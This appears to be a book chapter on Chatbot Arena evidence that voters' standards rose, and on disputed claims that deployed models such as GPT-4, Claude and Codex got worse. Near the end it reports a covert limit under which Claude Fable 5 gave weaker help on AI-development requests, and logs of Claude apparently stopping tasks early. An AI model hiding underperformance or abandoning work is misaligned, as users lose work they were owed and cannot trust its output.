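Hiding a model's name removes the effect of its label, but raters may still become stricter or more lenient over time. Testing this requires people to judge the same unchanged models for months without knowing which ones they are judging. Chatbot Arena collected such data while ranking models. Chen and colleagues, whose verdict model the first section described, analysed 1,260,967 of its votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that voters rejected the same pairs of models more and more often.

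### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

The research organisation LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they asked visitors to compare answers instead of scoring them because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading standard.

Visitors read the two unnamed answers and can continue the conversation before pressing one of the four buttons. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The organisers also filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker, since these could reveal a model's identity.

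The site favours pairs of models for which another vote would reduce uncertainty most, so it pairs closely matched models more often. It then calculates each model's rating from its wins and losses against all its opponents. On the scale that Chen and colleagues use, which is borrowed from chess, a gap of 400 points means that the higher-rated model is ten times as likely to win as to lose.

The leaderboard does not show how often people reject both answers. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread about the site, a user quotes ranking code that gives each model half a win whether the voter pressed "tie" or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues therefore used the individual votes, which LMSYS had published.

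The voters are reasonably good judges. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of the comparisons blind, checking facts with a search engine. Ordinary voters agreed with a student 73 to 83% of the time, while two students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on another. But Chiang and colleagues expect most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models, and these people may raise their standards faster than the general public.

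### Comparing each pair only with itself

Chen and colleagues first narrowed the 129 models in the log to 106 frozen ones. Of these, 33 are dated versions that companies offer, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 have public, fixed weights. The researchers excluded the other 23 names, such as gemini-pro, because each can refer to a model that changes. The log contains 2,231 different pairs of frozen models.

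An average over all these votes would be misleading because the mix of pairs kept changing. Suppose that in May voters reject both answers in 25% of 80 votes on a weak pair and 10% of 20 votes on a strong pair. The overall rate is 22%. By August voters have become stricter, and the rates are 30% and 15%. But the strong pair now gets 80 of the 100 votes, so the overall rate has fallen to 18%.

To avoid this problem, the researchers gave every pair its own baseline:

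probability of "both are bad" = *α_p* + *β* × months since May 2023

Here *α_p* is the baseline for pair *p*, and *β* is the monthly change that all pairs share. *β* depends only on how verdicts on the same two models differ between earlier and later votes, so the high baseline of a pair of poor models does not affect it. The comparison removes every fixed difference between models, but changes over time in the prompts, the voters or the website could still affect *β* and need separate tests.

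Votes cast in the same week may also rise or fall together, for instance after a news story about AI. Chen and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated their standard errors. If they had allowed only for similarities between votes on the same pair, the standard error of their main result would have been 0.07 points instead of 0.18.

### More rejections of the same models

Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month over the whole period, and by 1.91 points a month in 2024 alone. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%.

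Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The pairs include small open models and some of the strongest models of 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0. This comparison needs no regression, but the pairs are not independent tests, since some share a model and all the votes came from the same website in the same months.

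The speed of the rise is less certain than its direction. Most of the votes (92%) are from 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair of models that stayed in the data for only about two months. The long trend is therefore pieced together from short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs with votes spanning at least six months, which were mostly older open models, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

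Chen and colleagues' month-by-month estimates also rise more slowly than their headline figure of about 21 points a year, which they calculated by multiplying the monthly trend by twelve. In the monthly estimates, the share for a given pair is 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or about 14 points a year.

Even the August estimate may be too high. On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, daily traffic rose by nearly a third and the share of rejections jumped by 8.7 points. The site added a new OpenAI model at about the same time. Chiang and colleagues mention that new models bring bursts of voting, so the site may have attracted different people that week. Without that week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

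### Why careless voting is an unlikely explanation

Over the same months, voters who chose one answer kept choosing the stronger model about as often as before. In 2024 it won 66.5% of these decisive votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Given the uncertainty, its share could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points over the year's 7.4 months of data, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

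Random voting would have changed the ranking. Voters pressing one of the four buttons at random would choose "both are bad" only a quarter of the time, so about four in five voters would have to do this to raise rejections from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of decisive votes would then fall from about 66% to 54%. Voters also did not simply find it harder to choose, since the share of ties barely changed. The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the answers.

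The flat ranking does not rule out one kind of careless voting. If bored voters press "both are bad" without reading, they remove votes from strong and weak models in equal proportion, so the stronger model's share of the remaining votes stays the same.

The ranking was also less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level. From December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The early figures are based on few votes and a small set of models, so the fall may mean little, but the evidence for a stable ranking comes from late 2023 and 2024.

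Votes alone can't show whether voters raised their threshold or read more closely, but Chiang and colleagues' check on their voters gives a hint. Ordinary voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-3.5-Turbo in 76% of the sampled comparisons, while the two students who checked the facts preferred it in 83% and 89%. Careful reading therefore seems to favour the stronger model. If Arena's voters had started to read much more closely, the stronger model's share should have risen, but in 2024 it did not. This is only weak evidence for a higher threshold, because the students may have differed from the voters in other ways too.

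### Harder prompts, altered models and website changes

Voters could also reject the same models more often because the answers got worse, even though the models' weights were fixed. Chen and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis on parts of the data where a particular cause of worse answers should matter less.

| Possible cause | Votes in the comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
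|---|---|---|
| Main result | All pairs of frozen models | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | All pairs, adjusted for language, coding, maths and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Altered serving | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Altered serving | Models with fixed open weights | 2.12 |
| Altered serving | Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
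| Website changes | Within periods between the 11 largest changes | 2.61 |
| Website changes | Within periods between all 56 changes | 1.03 |

LMSYS used a language model to tag every prompt by the same written criteria, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. Adjusting for these tags hardly changed the trend. The trend was smaller but still clear for easy prompts, so harder questions may explain part of the rise. It also appeared in each of the seven most common languages, from 1.52 points a month in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean.

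The published log contains no text, so these tags are the only record of what people asked. A request for a short essay might get the same tags as a request for one that follows ten style rules. The log marks prompts that recur often, and for these the trend was 1.61 points a month. But there are few of them, and with a standard error of 0.96, the true trend could be zero.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much the unrecorded features of prompts would have to matter to explain the whole trend. Under the standard assumption that a complete description of the prompts could explain at most 2.6% of the variation in votes on a given pair, the unrecorded features would need to be 36 times as influential as the recorded ones. If a complete description could explain 10%, they would need to be only 2.7 times as influential. The larger figure is too reassuring, because prompts that look alike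 in the log may differ considerably in what they require of a model.

A change to a model's hidden instructions or its limit on answer length often affects how much the model writes, which the log records. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked passed their test for stable answer length. Answers from gpt-4-0125-preview, for example, got about 4% shorter each month. Users may have caused some of these changes by asking for different things.

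The trend was 1.16 points a month among pairs of the eight stable models, and 0.97 when both models were also dated versions from a company. These are among the smallest figures in the study, so changes in how models were served could explain some of the rise. The difference from the main result does not show how much, though, because the subsets also cover different models and months. Answer length also misses any change that makes answers worse without changing their length.

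A stronger argument against altered serving is that the rise was so widespread. Of the 18 frozen models with the most votes over several months, 17 had a significant rise in rejections on their own pairs, and the trend in other models' pairs accounted for most of that rise. For altered serving to explain this, many models from different developers would have had to get worse at a similar pace. Evaluators can use the shared trend to correct ratings.

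**Website changes.** A redesign could make "both are bad" easier to find or press. The site's code is public, and 56 updates changed the voting page during the study, 11 of them substantially. If a redesign were responsible, the rejection rate should have jumped when it went live. At the 11 large changes, the rate shifted up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as at 36 arbitrary dates. Only two of those 11 shifts were statistically significant, and both were falls.

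Rejections also kept rising between changes to the page, by an estimated 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the researchers divided the period. The dates of the changes are when programmers changed the code, so the public may have seen the new page slightly later.

### The same voters and new voters

Rejections could also rise without anyone becoming stricter, if more critical users replaced lenient early ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed individual voters. Among the 24,508 who voted over at least a month, a voter's own rejections of frozen pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. In the rare cases where a voter judged the same pair again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points a month (standard error 0.68). A changing crowd cannot explain these results if each voter in the data is one person.

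That condition may not hold. Arena identifies voters by network address, which appears as a code in the published log. Everyone in an office may share one address, and one person may have different addresses at home and at work. If one student votes from a university's address in January and another votes from it in June, any difference between their votes looks like a change in one voter. Chen and colleagues cannot tell how often this happens.

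Evidence from named participants would avoid the problem, but little of it concerns AI answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), researchers recorded people's moral preferences over several sessions and trained AI models to predict them. In three of the four settings tested, the predictions for some participants got worse over time, as would happen if their preferences had changed. The study supports the idea that a person's judgements drift, though not that they become stricter.

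Later newcomers to Arena were also stricter than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues took only the first recorded vote from each address and compared people who arrived at different times. The chance that a voter's first vote on a given pair was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. By August 2024 it was 11.6 points higher than in May 2023.

These people had no earlier votes on record, so practice on Arena should not have made them stricter. They may already have used better chatbots elsewhere. But the first-vote comparison involves different people, and those who discovered the site in 2024 may have been more demanding from the start. Some were probably regular voters whose new addresses made them look like newcomers.

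Practice on the site may still explain part of the rise. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject a given pair than those with fewer votes. When the researchers controlled for the number of earlier votes, the trend within voters fell from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month. The rise does not depend on the most active 1% of voters, who cast 22% of the votes. Excluding them lowers the main trend only to 1.65 points a month.

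### Whether one strong answer makes the next look worse

Arena is well suited to testing for momentary contrast because the site chooses which models each voter sees. Chen and colleagues checked whether the strength of the better model in a voter's previous comparison affected the voter's next verdict on a pair of models that had not changed.

The strength of the earlier model had almost no effect on the chance of a rejection. When the earlier model was 100 rating points stronger, that chance was 0.11 percentage points lower, which is not distinguishable from zero. Comparing each voter only with themselves gave a fall of 0.25 percentage points, which is small but statistically significant, whereas momentary contrast would have produced a rise. The test covers only people who stayed to vote again, so it would miss anyone who left after a disappointing second answer.

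Voters showed no clearer sign of a sudden reaction when new leading models appeared. Rejections of frozen pairs fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, but rose by about five points when GPT-4o appeared the next month.

Adaptation-level theory predicts this slow rise with no momentary contrast, but the log is not enough to establish that better AI caused it. The log doesn't record which other systems the voters used, and the average quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time (correlation 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. For example, if people increasingly relied on chatbots for their jobs, they might have become less tolerant of mistakes even without seeing better models.

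To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people use a stronger AI and others use a weaker one, and then everyone rates the same saved answers.

### Better models and the rejection rate

The models on Arena improved greatly during the study. A model picked from the August 2024 comparisons would be expected to score about 78% against one picked from the May 2023 comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Yet across all votes, including those on models that could change, people pressed "both are bad" 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Chen and colleagues compare this to the hedonic treadmill.

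The comparison depends partly on its last month, August 2024, which included the sudden jump and had the highest rejection rate of any month in the study. Between the first and last months, the rate had been as low as 13.8%. Without the jump, the models' progress might have appeared to reduce rejections a little.

*What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by a member of Arena's staff, reports a large fall in the rate for comparisons between the site's top 25 models. The rate was about 17 to 20% before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became available. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest figures. The rate for mathematics started at 25 to 27% and fell a long way, while the rate for creative writing fell less.

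Some of the fall may come from looking only at the top 25. Chen and colleagues list 17 models in May 2023, so a top 25 from that month would have included every model on the site. Gostev has data on roughly 700 models, and a top 25 from a much larger field is more selective. But the rejection rate for expert software questions also fell over a shorter and more recent period, from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

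These figures are consistent with the rise for unchanged models, because rejections can fall across the site while they rise for every unchanged pair. Suppose voters require answers worth 62 points and reject a model whose answers are worth 60. If they later require 72 points, that model falls twelve points short instead of two, but voters accept new models whose answers are worth 80. The treadmill describes the 15 months that Chen and colleagues studied. Since then, models seem to have improved faster than voters' standards rose.

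Gostev's figures don't show whether standards kept rising, because the models and the prompts both changed. He thinks people's expectations shifted, and says they now ask much harder questions than they did three years ago. Testing for a continued rise would require votes cast after August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models, which are harder to find. Arena, as the site is now called, can retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, which ends the record for every pair that includes it.

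The voting procedure has also changed. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a new version of the site launched in May 2025 lets people continue a conversation after they vote and see the models' names. Two new models then take over, with the previous winning answer included in the conversation they receive. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, still describes new models taking over after each vote. Later votes therefore depend partly on what an earlier model wrote. Researchers who want results comparable with the older log should leave out votes after the first in a session, which make up about 30% of votes in LMArena's data.

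LMArena has also published 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 with their full text and votes, including "both are bad". If users' standards were still rising at the old rate, the share of "both are bad" votes for an unchanged pair of models should have risen by five or six points over those months. The redesign came in the middle of this period, so a researcher would have to look for the trend separately before and after it. The text would also let them compare votes on similar prompts and check whether the answers had become worse, which the older log did not allow.

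## Complaints that a deployed model has got worse

Users often complain that a chatbot they rely on has become "dumber". Some of these complaints may come from rising standards, since Chatbot Arena's voters rejected unchanged models more and more often. But companies also change their systems, sometimes without telling anyone, and users usually can't tell whether they have.

A deployed model is one that people use through an app or an online service. Its weights, its settings and the product around it can all change. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they change only if the company trains the model further or replaces it. The settings are what the company sends with each request, such as hidden instructions or how much the model should reason before it answers. The surrounding product is everything else between the user and the weights, including the servers,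 the software that chooses which model answers, and the program that decides how much of the conversation the model receives. Users can therefore be right that the answers have got worse even when the company truthfully says that the weights are the same.

A provider can also put new weights behind an old model name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

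### GPT-4 in 2023

By July 2023, many enthusiasts had been saying for a couple of months that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. Some believed that OpenAI had weakened it to save money, which the company denied. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, then published results that seemed to prove the users right. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

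Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that people had misread the study. They distinguished a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first round of training. Companies then regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper training called fine-tuning.

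All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. On a test made up only of primes, the March version would therefore score nearly 100% and the June version nearly zero, even if neither could tell primes from composites. They also pointed out that the coding test marked the June version down for adding text around its programs, without checking whether the programs were correct.

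The revised paper adds 500 composite numbers and a second mathematical task, counting the "happy numbers" in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The paper also compares prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| GPT-4's accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, told to reason in steps | 84.0% | 51.1% |
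| Prime or composite, no such instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, told to reason in steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, no such instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |

These figures support much of the criticism. Without the instruction, the June version did about nine points worse on one task and five points better on the other. The large falls appear only with the instruction, which the June version did not follow. Its average answer on the prime test was four characters long, compared with 638 in March. GPT-4 may still have been able to do the work, but a prompt that used to make it do so no longer did.

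But the March version was doing more than guessing, since its scores imply that it got about 70% of the composite numbers right. It could apparently spot the easy ones by working through the steps. About four in five composites in the revised test's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen composites with no factor below 30.

The study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed that two versions of GPT-4 behaved differently, but not that ChatGPT's users were getting worse answers in their everyday work. From March to June, GPT-4 improved at questions that require combining several facts. The study also cites ChatLog, a project that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most scores moved by less than 5%. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was getting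 better or worse.

Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought that people were probably noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He was more troubled that OpenAI published no notes on what it changed. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a change in behaviour can break a working method that someone has built around a model, and that knowing the capability still exists doesn't help that person much. The users' complaint could therefore be justified even if GPT-4 was as capable as before.

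### Identical files in 2024

In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 models had got worse since their launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that tens of thousands of servers all loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. He said the company had also not changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

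Similar complaints followed later that year about a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* (2024), a popular Reddit post said that Claude now forgot tasks quickly and struggled with basic coding. Anthropic's Alex Albert replied that an investigation had found no widespread problems and that the company had not changed the model or the system that runs it. Anthropic also began publishing the hidden instructions used in its apps.

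The Decoder suggests that users had grown used to what AI can do and expected too much of it. It also mentions ordinary variation, since even a reliable prompt sometimes gets a poor answer, and asking again usually fixes it.

The 2024 complaints are the most likely case of a public outcry about a system that had not changed. But the only evidence that it had not changed is the company's own statements, and identical model files do not guarantee identical answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the company found an error in how some of its servers ran Claude. A model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and at a temperature of zero it should always choose the most likely one. These servers occasionally dropped that token. Nothing connects this error to the complaints, but comparing model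 files could not have revealed it.

### Server faults in August 2025

The same report describes three faults that did make Claude's answers worse. Users began to complain in early August 2025. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month.

The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread its traffic made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers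 while others got none.

The other two faults date from 25 and 26 August. One sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a person writing in English might see a Thai word in the reply. The other made a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens occasionally return completely wrong ones. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

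None of these faults involved new weights or a deliberate change of settings. Anthropic's routine tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the tests were noisy. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

The company's account is more convincing than its denials in 2024, because the company now admits to faults and gives dates and shares of traffic that fit the growing complaints. But the account doesn't show that every complaint was justified. In the first three weeks of August, only the routing error was active, and it affected under 1% of requests. Some of the people who complained then were probably affected by it, but others may have been unlucky or come to expect more.

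### GPT-5 and a blind test on social media

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and stopped letting ChatGPT users choose its older models, including the popular GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit forum filling up with complaints. Some people had lost a model their work depended on, and others felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

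Nobody disputed that GPT-5 had different weights from its predecessor, but people disagreed about whether it was better. OpenAI had deliberately reduced flattery, cutting the rate of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% in its tests, according to VentureBeat (2025). People tend to rate flattering replies more highly, so some would probably have liked GPT-5 less even if its replies were just as useful.

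OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the software that chooses which version of the model answers had also broken for part of the day before his post, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) suggests that grand promises before the launch deepened the disappointment, which would be a contrast effect, but nobody tested this.

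An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two models without knowing which was which. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two answers in each, and learned at the end which model they had preferred. VentureBeat reports, without giving counts, that a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o.

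The posted results are weak evidence of what ChatGPT's users as a whole preferred. People chose whether to take the test and whether to post their result, and both choices may depend on their opinions. Suppose 1,000 people took the test, and 450 preferred GPT-5 while 550 preferred GPT-4o. If 30% of the first group posted their result, perhaps because it surprised them, and 20% of the second group did, 135 of the 245 posts (55%) would favour GPT-5, although only 45% of the people who took the test preferred it. People could also repeat the test and post only the result they liked, or invent a result.

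Individual results are also noisy. Someone who picks at random in five rounds has a 37.5% chance of choosing the same model at least four times.

The test also left out much of what people had complained about. The developer told both models to give short, unformatted answers so that visitors couldn't easily tell them apart, but this removed some of GPT-4o's expansive style. Visitors judged ready-made answers to set prompts, so they couldn't compare how the models responded to them over a long conversation. The developer also used a version of GPT-5 that did not reason before answering, which bypassed the software that had failed at launch. A person could therefore reasonably prefer GPT-5 in this test and still miss GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

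### Small faults in Codex

OpenAI faced another wave of complaints that autumn, about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo and the Codex team (2025) report in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither their own use of Codex nor their main product statistics had shown a problem. They investigated anyway, moving all OpenAI staff to the same setup as outside users and checking more than 100 user reports a day.

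OpenAI found several small problems with Codex, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarised long conversations to save space, and its accuracy fell with each summary in a session. More sessions were becoming long enough to be summarised, and users were connecting more external tools. The answers could therefore get worse because people were using Codex differently, even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

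The investigation may have missed a fault in the Codex program. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a developer called johnzfitch describes the fault, which OpenAI shipped on 1 October, a month before publishing its findings. johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. The fault cannot explain the earliest complaints, which began around the launch of a new Codex model in mid-September.

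### Claude Code in spring 2026

The best-documented dispute concerns Claude Code and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading public model in early 2026. By April, many developers were complaining that the model ignored instructions, abandoned tasks and made careless mistakes. Some called this "AI shrinkflation", meaning they were paying the same price for less. VentureBeat (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently tightened its usage limits at busy times, which gave people reason to suspect the company was cutting back on quality too.

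The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, who posted it on 2 April on GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults. It drew on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published under the username benvanik (2026), contains the same analysis, with a note that Claude produced it from the user's own data.

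| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The first two measures record what the software did, so a change in the user's mood could not directly alter them. That makes them much better evidence than a feeling that Claude had become lazy. The third measure depends partly on the user's patience, as does another in the report, the share of prompts containing signs of frustration, which rose from 5.8% to 9.8%.

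The comparison still has serious weaknesses, because all the logs come from one very demanding setup and the user's work changed at the same time. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project, then in early March moved to five to ten or more across ten projects. Different work may require less reading per edit, just as a different mix of model pairs can change Chatbot Arena's overall rejection rate.

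The "good" period is also short. Judging from its percentages, it contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later period, and most of the January logs no longer existed. The number of files read per edit was already falling during the good period, from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 the following week.

The report also counts 173 cases after 8 March, and none before, in which a script detected Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility. But the user wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so the lack of earlier cases is weak evidence that the behaviour was new.

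The report mainly argued that Claude had begun to reason less before acting. Claude Code had stopped displaying the reasoning, so the report estimated its length from the length of a coded signature attached to each passage. Where both the reasoning and the signature were available, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the typical length of the reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February.

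Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, but he confirmed two changes to the settings. From 9 February, Opus 4.6 adjusted how long it reasoned for each request, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. In early March, the company lowered the default effort level to medium. Cherny said that Claude Code had shown users a message about the lower default and let them change it back.

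Some users had missed the message about the new default. One wrote in the same discussion that they learned of it only after the quality of Claude's work had plunged. This suggests that people could notice the change without expecting it, though the account comes from memory. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that some paying users of Anthropic's other apps could not raise the effort level. Nolan also quotes a research manager at Microsoft who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude sloppy.

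Cherny later examined five conversations from a user who had used high effort throughout. Claude had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning, but its answers were correct on turns where it reasoned deeply. He suspected that adaptive thinking was the cause and suggested switching it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, while another reported already getting similarly poor results with it off. Both knew which setting they were using, so their expectations may have influenced what they saw. They were also working on different tasks.

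**The benchmark.** On 12 April, a company called BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its test of how often models invent facts, and from second place to tenth. The post spread widely as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. But Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. VentureBeat reports that on the six shared tasks, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single result that BridgeMind had not repeated. (The article does not explain why the earlier score on these tasks differs from the 83.3% first announced.)

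With so few tasks, one different answer can move a score by several points without any change to the model. The larger set may also be harder. If the 24 new tasks had been in the first test, Opus 4.6 might have scored 68% then too.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said on 11 April that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims and did not degrade its models to cope with demand. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

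| Change | Dates in 2026 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Settings |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Surrounding product |
| Hidden instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Settings |

Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium because, at high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort, with much shorter waits. Most people kept the new default, but the company reversed it after further complaints. According to VentureBeat, the public list of changes for 7 April mentions business customers and people who pay per request but not individual subscribers, so some people may have stayed on medium effort for longer.

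The bug came from an attempt to reduce computation. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, it deleted older reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it had become forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

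In the third change, Anthropic instructed Claude to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction.

The weights had not changed, and Anthropic says that developers who connected to its models directly were unaffected. Testing the model that way would therefore have revealed no problem, even while Claude Code's users were getting worse results. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were based on real problems, which came from the software around the models.

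The instruction to write less came after the session logs and the viral benchmark, so it cannot explain either. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in force on 12 April, when BridgeMind published its benchmark result, though BridgeMind may have run the test earlier. Its post seemed to offer the strongest evidence of a decline, but it probably had little to do with the real faults.

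The account also leaves part of the log analysis unexplained. Claude was already reading fewer files and apparently reasoning less in February, before the first of the three changes. Adaptive thinking could be responsible, as Cherny suggested, but Anthropic does not list it among the causes. The user's growing workload could also explain some of the decline. Separating the two would require rerunning the February tasks with adaptive thinking on and off.

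### Limits that Anthropic chose

In its April account, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Two months later, it released Claude Fable 5 with a policy of giving less effective help on requests aimed at developing advanced language models. Anthropic described the policy in documentation published with the model, but did not tell users when it applied to their requests. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, according to Willison (2026).

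The software around a model could also change which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's software screened prompts for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In the company's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so someone could blame Fable 5 for an answer that Opus 4.8 wrote.

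These limits show that a provider can deliberately reduce the quality of some answers in ways users cannot see, and that a general denial does not prove a particular complaint wrong. However, the limits were part of the release, so they are not an example of a model getting worse over time.

### Two ways to be wrong

People can dismiss a real decline as imagination, and they can also complain of a decline when the system has not changed. The blind votes on frozen models are better evidence of mistaken complaints than any of these public disputes, because in 2024 only Anthropic could check what it had changed. The viral benchmark is nearly as good evidence, since the 15-point drop it showed came from a difference between two tests.

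The second error happened in spring 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentioned the theory that users had grown used to the model. The theory was reasonable in general, but Anthropic had already lowered the default effort level and later confirmed a bug. Users' standards can also rise while the product gets worse, in which case the faults explain only some of the complaints.

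A steady flow of mistaken complaints makes real faults harder to find. Suppose a company gets 100 mistaken complaints in an ordinary week, and chance moves that number up or down by about ten. A fault that causes ten more complaints is hard to distinguish from this normal variation. Only one complaint in eleven is due to the fault, so an engineer who checks ten at random has about a 39% chance of picking none that it caused, and might then conclude that users are imagining things.

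Some complaints are more informative than others. A person whose standards have risen may find an answer shallow that would have pleased them a year earlier, but higher standards don't explain a Thai word in an English reply. A report that Claude forgets its plan after an hour's break is also more useful than a report that it feels dumber, because engineers can try to reproduce the problem.

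## Felt improvement set against measured improvement

Most complaints are about whether a system has changed. Users also form opinions about how much a system helps them, and researchers can test these by asking people how much an AI helped, measuring how much it did, and comparing the two. To measure the help, they have to find out how the work would have gone without it. Nobody can do the same task twice as if for the first time, so researchers randomly assign tasks or people to work with or without AI and compare the averages. For working time, the effect is

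*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% means that tasks took half as long with AI, and +50% means that they took half as long again.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

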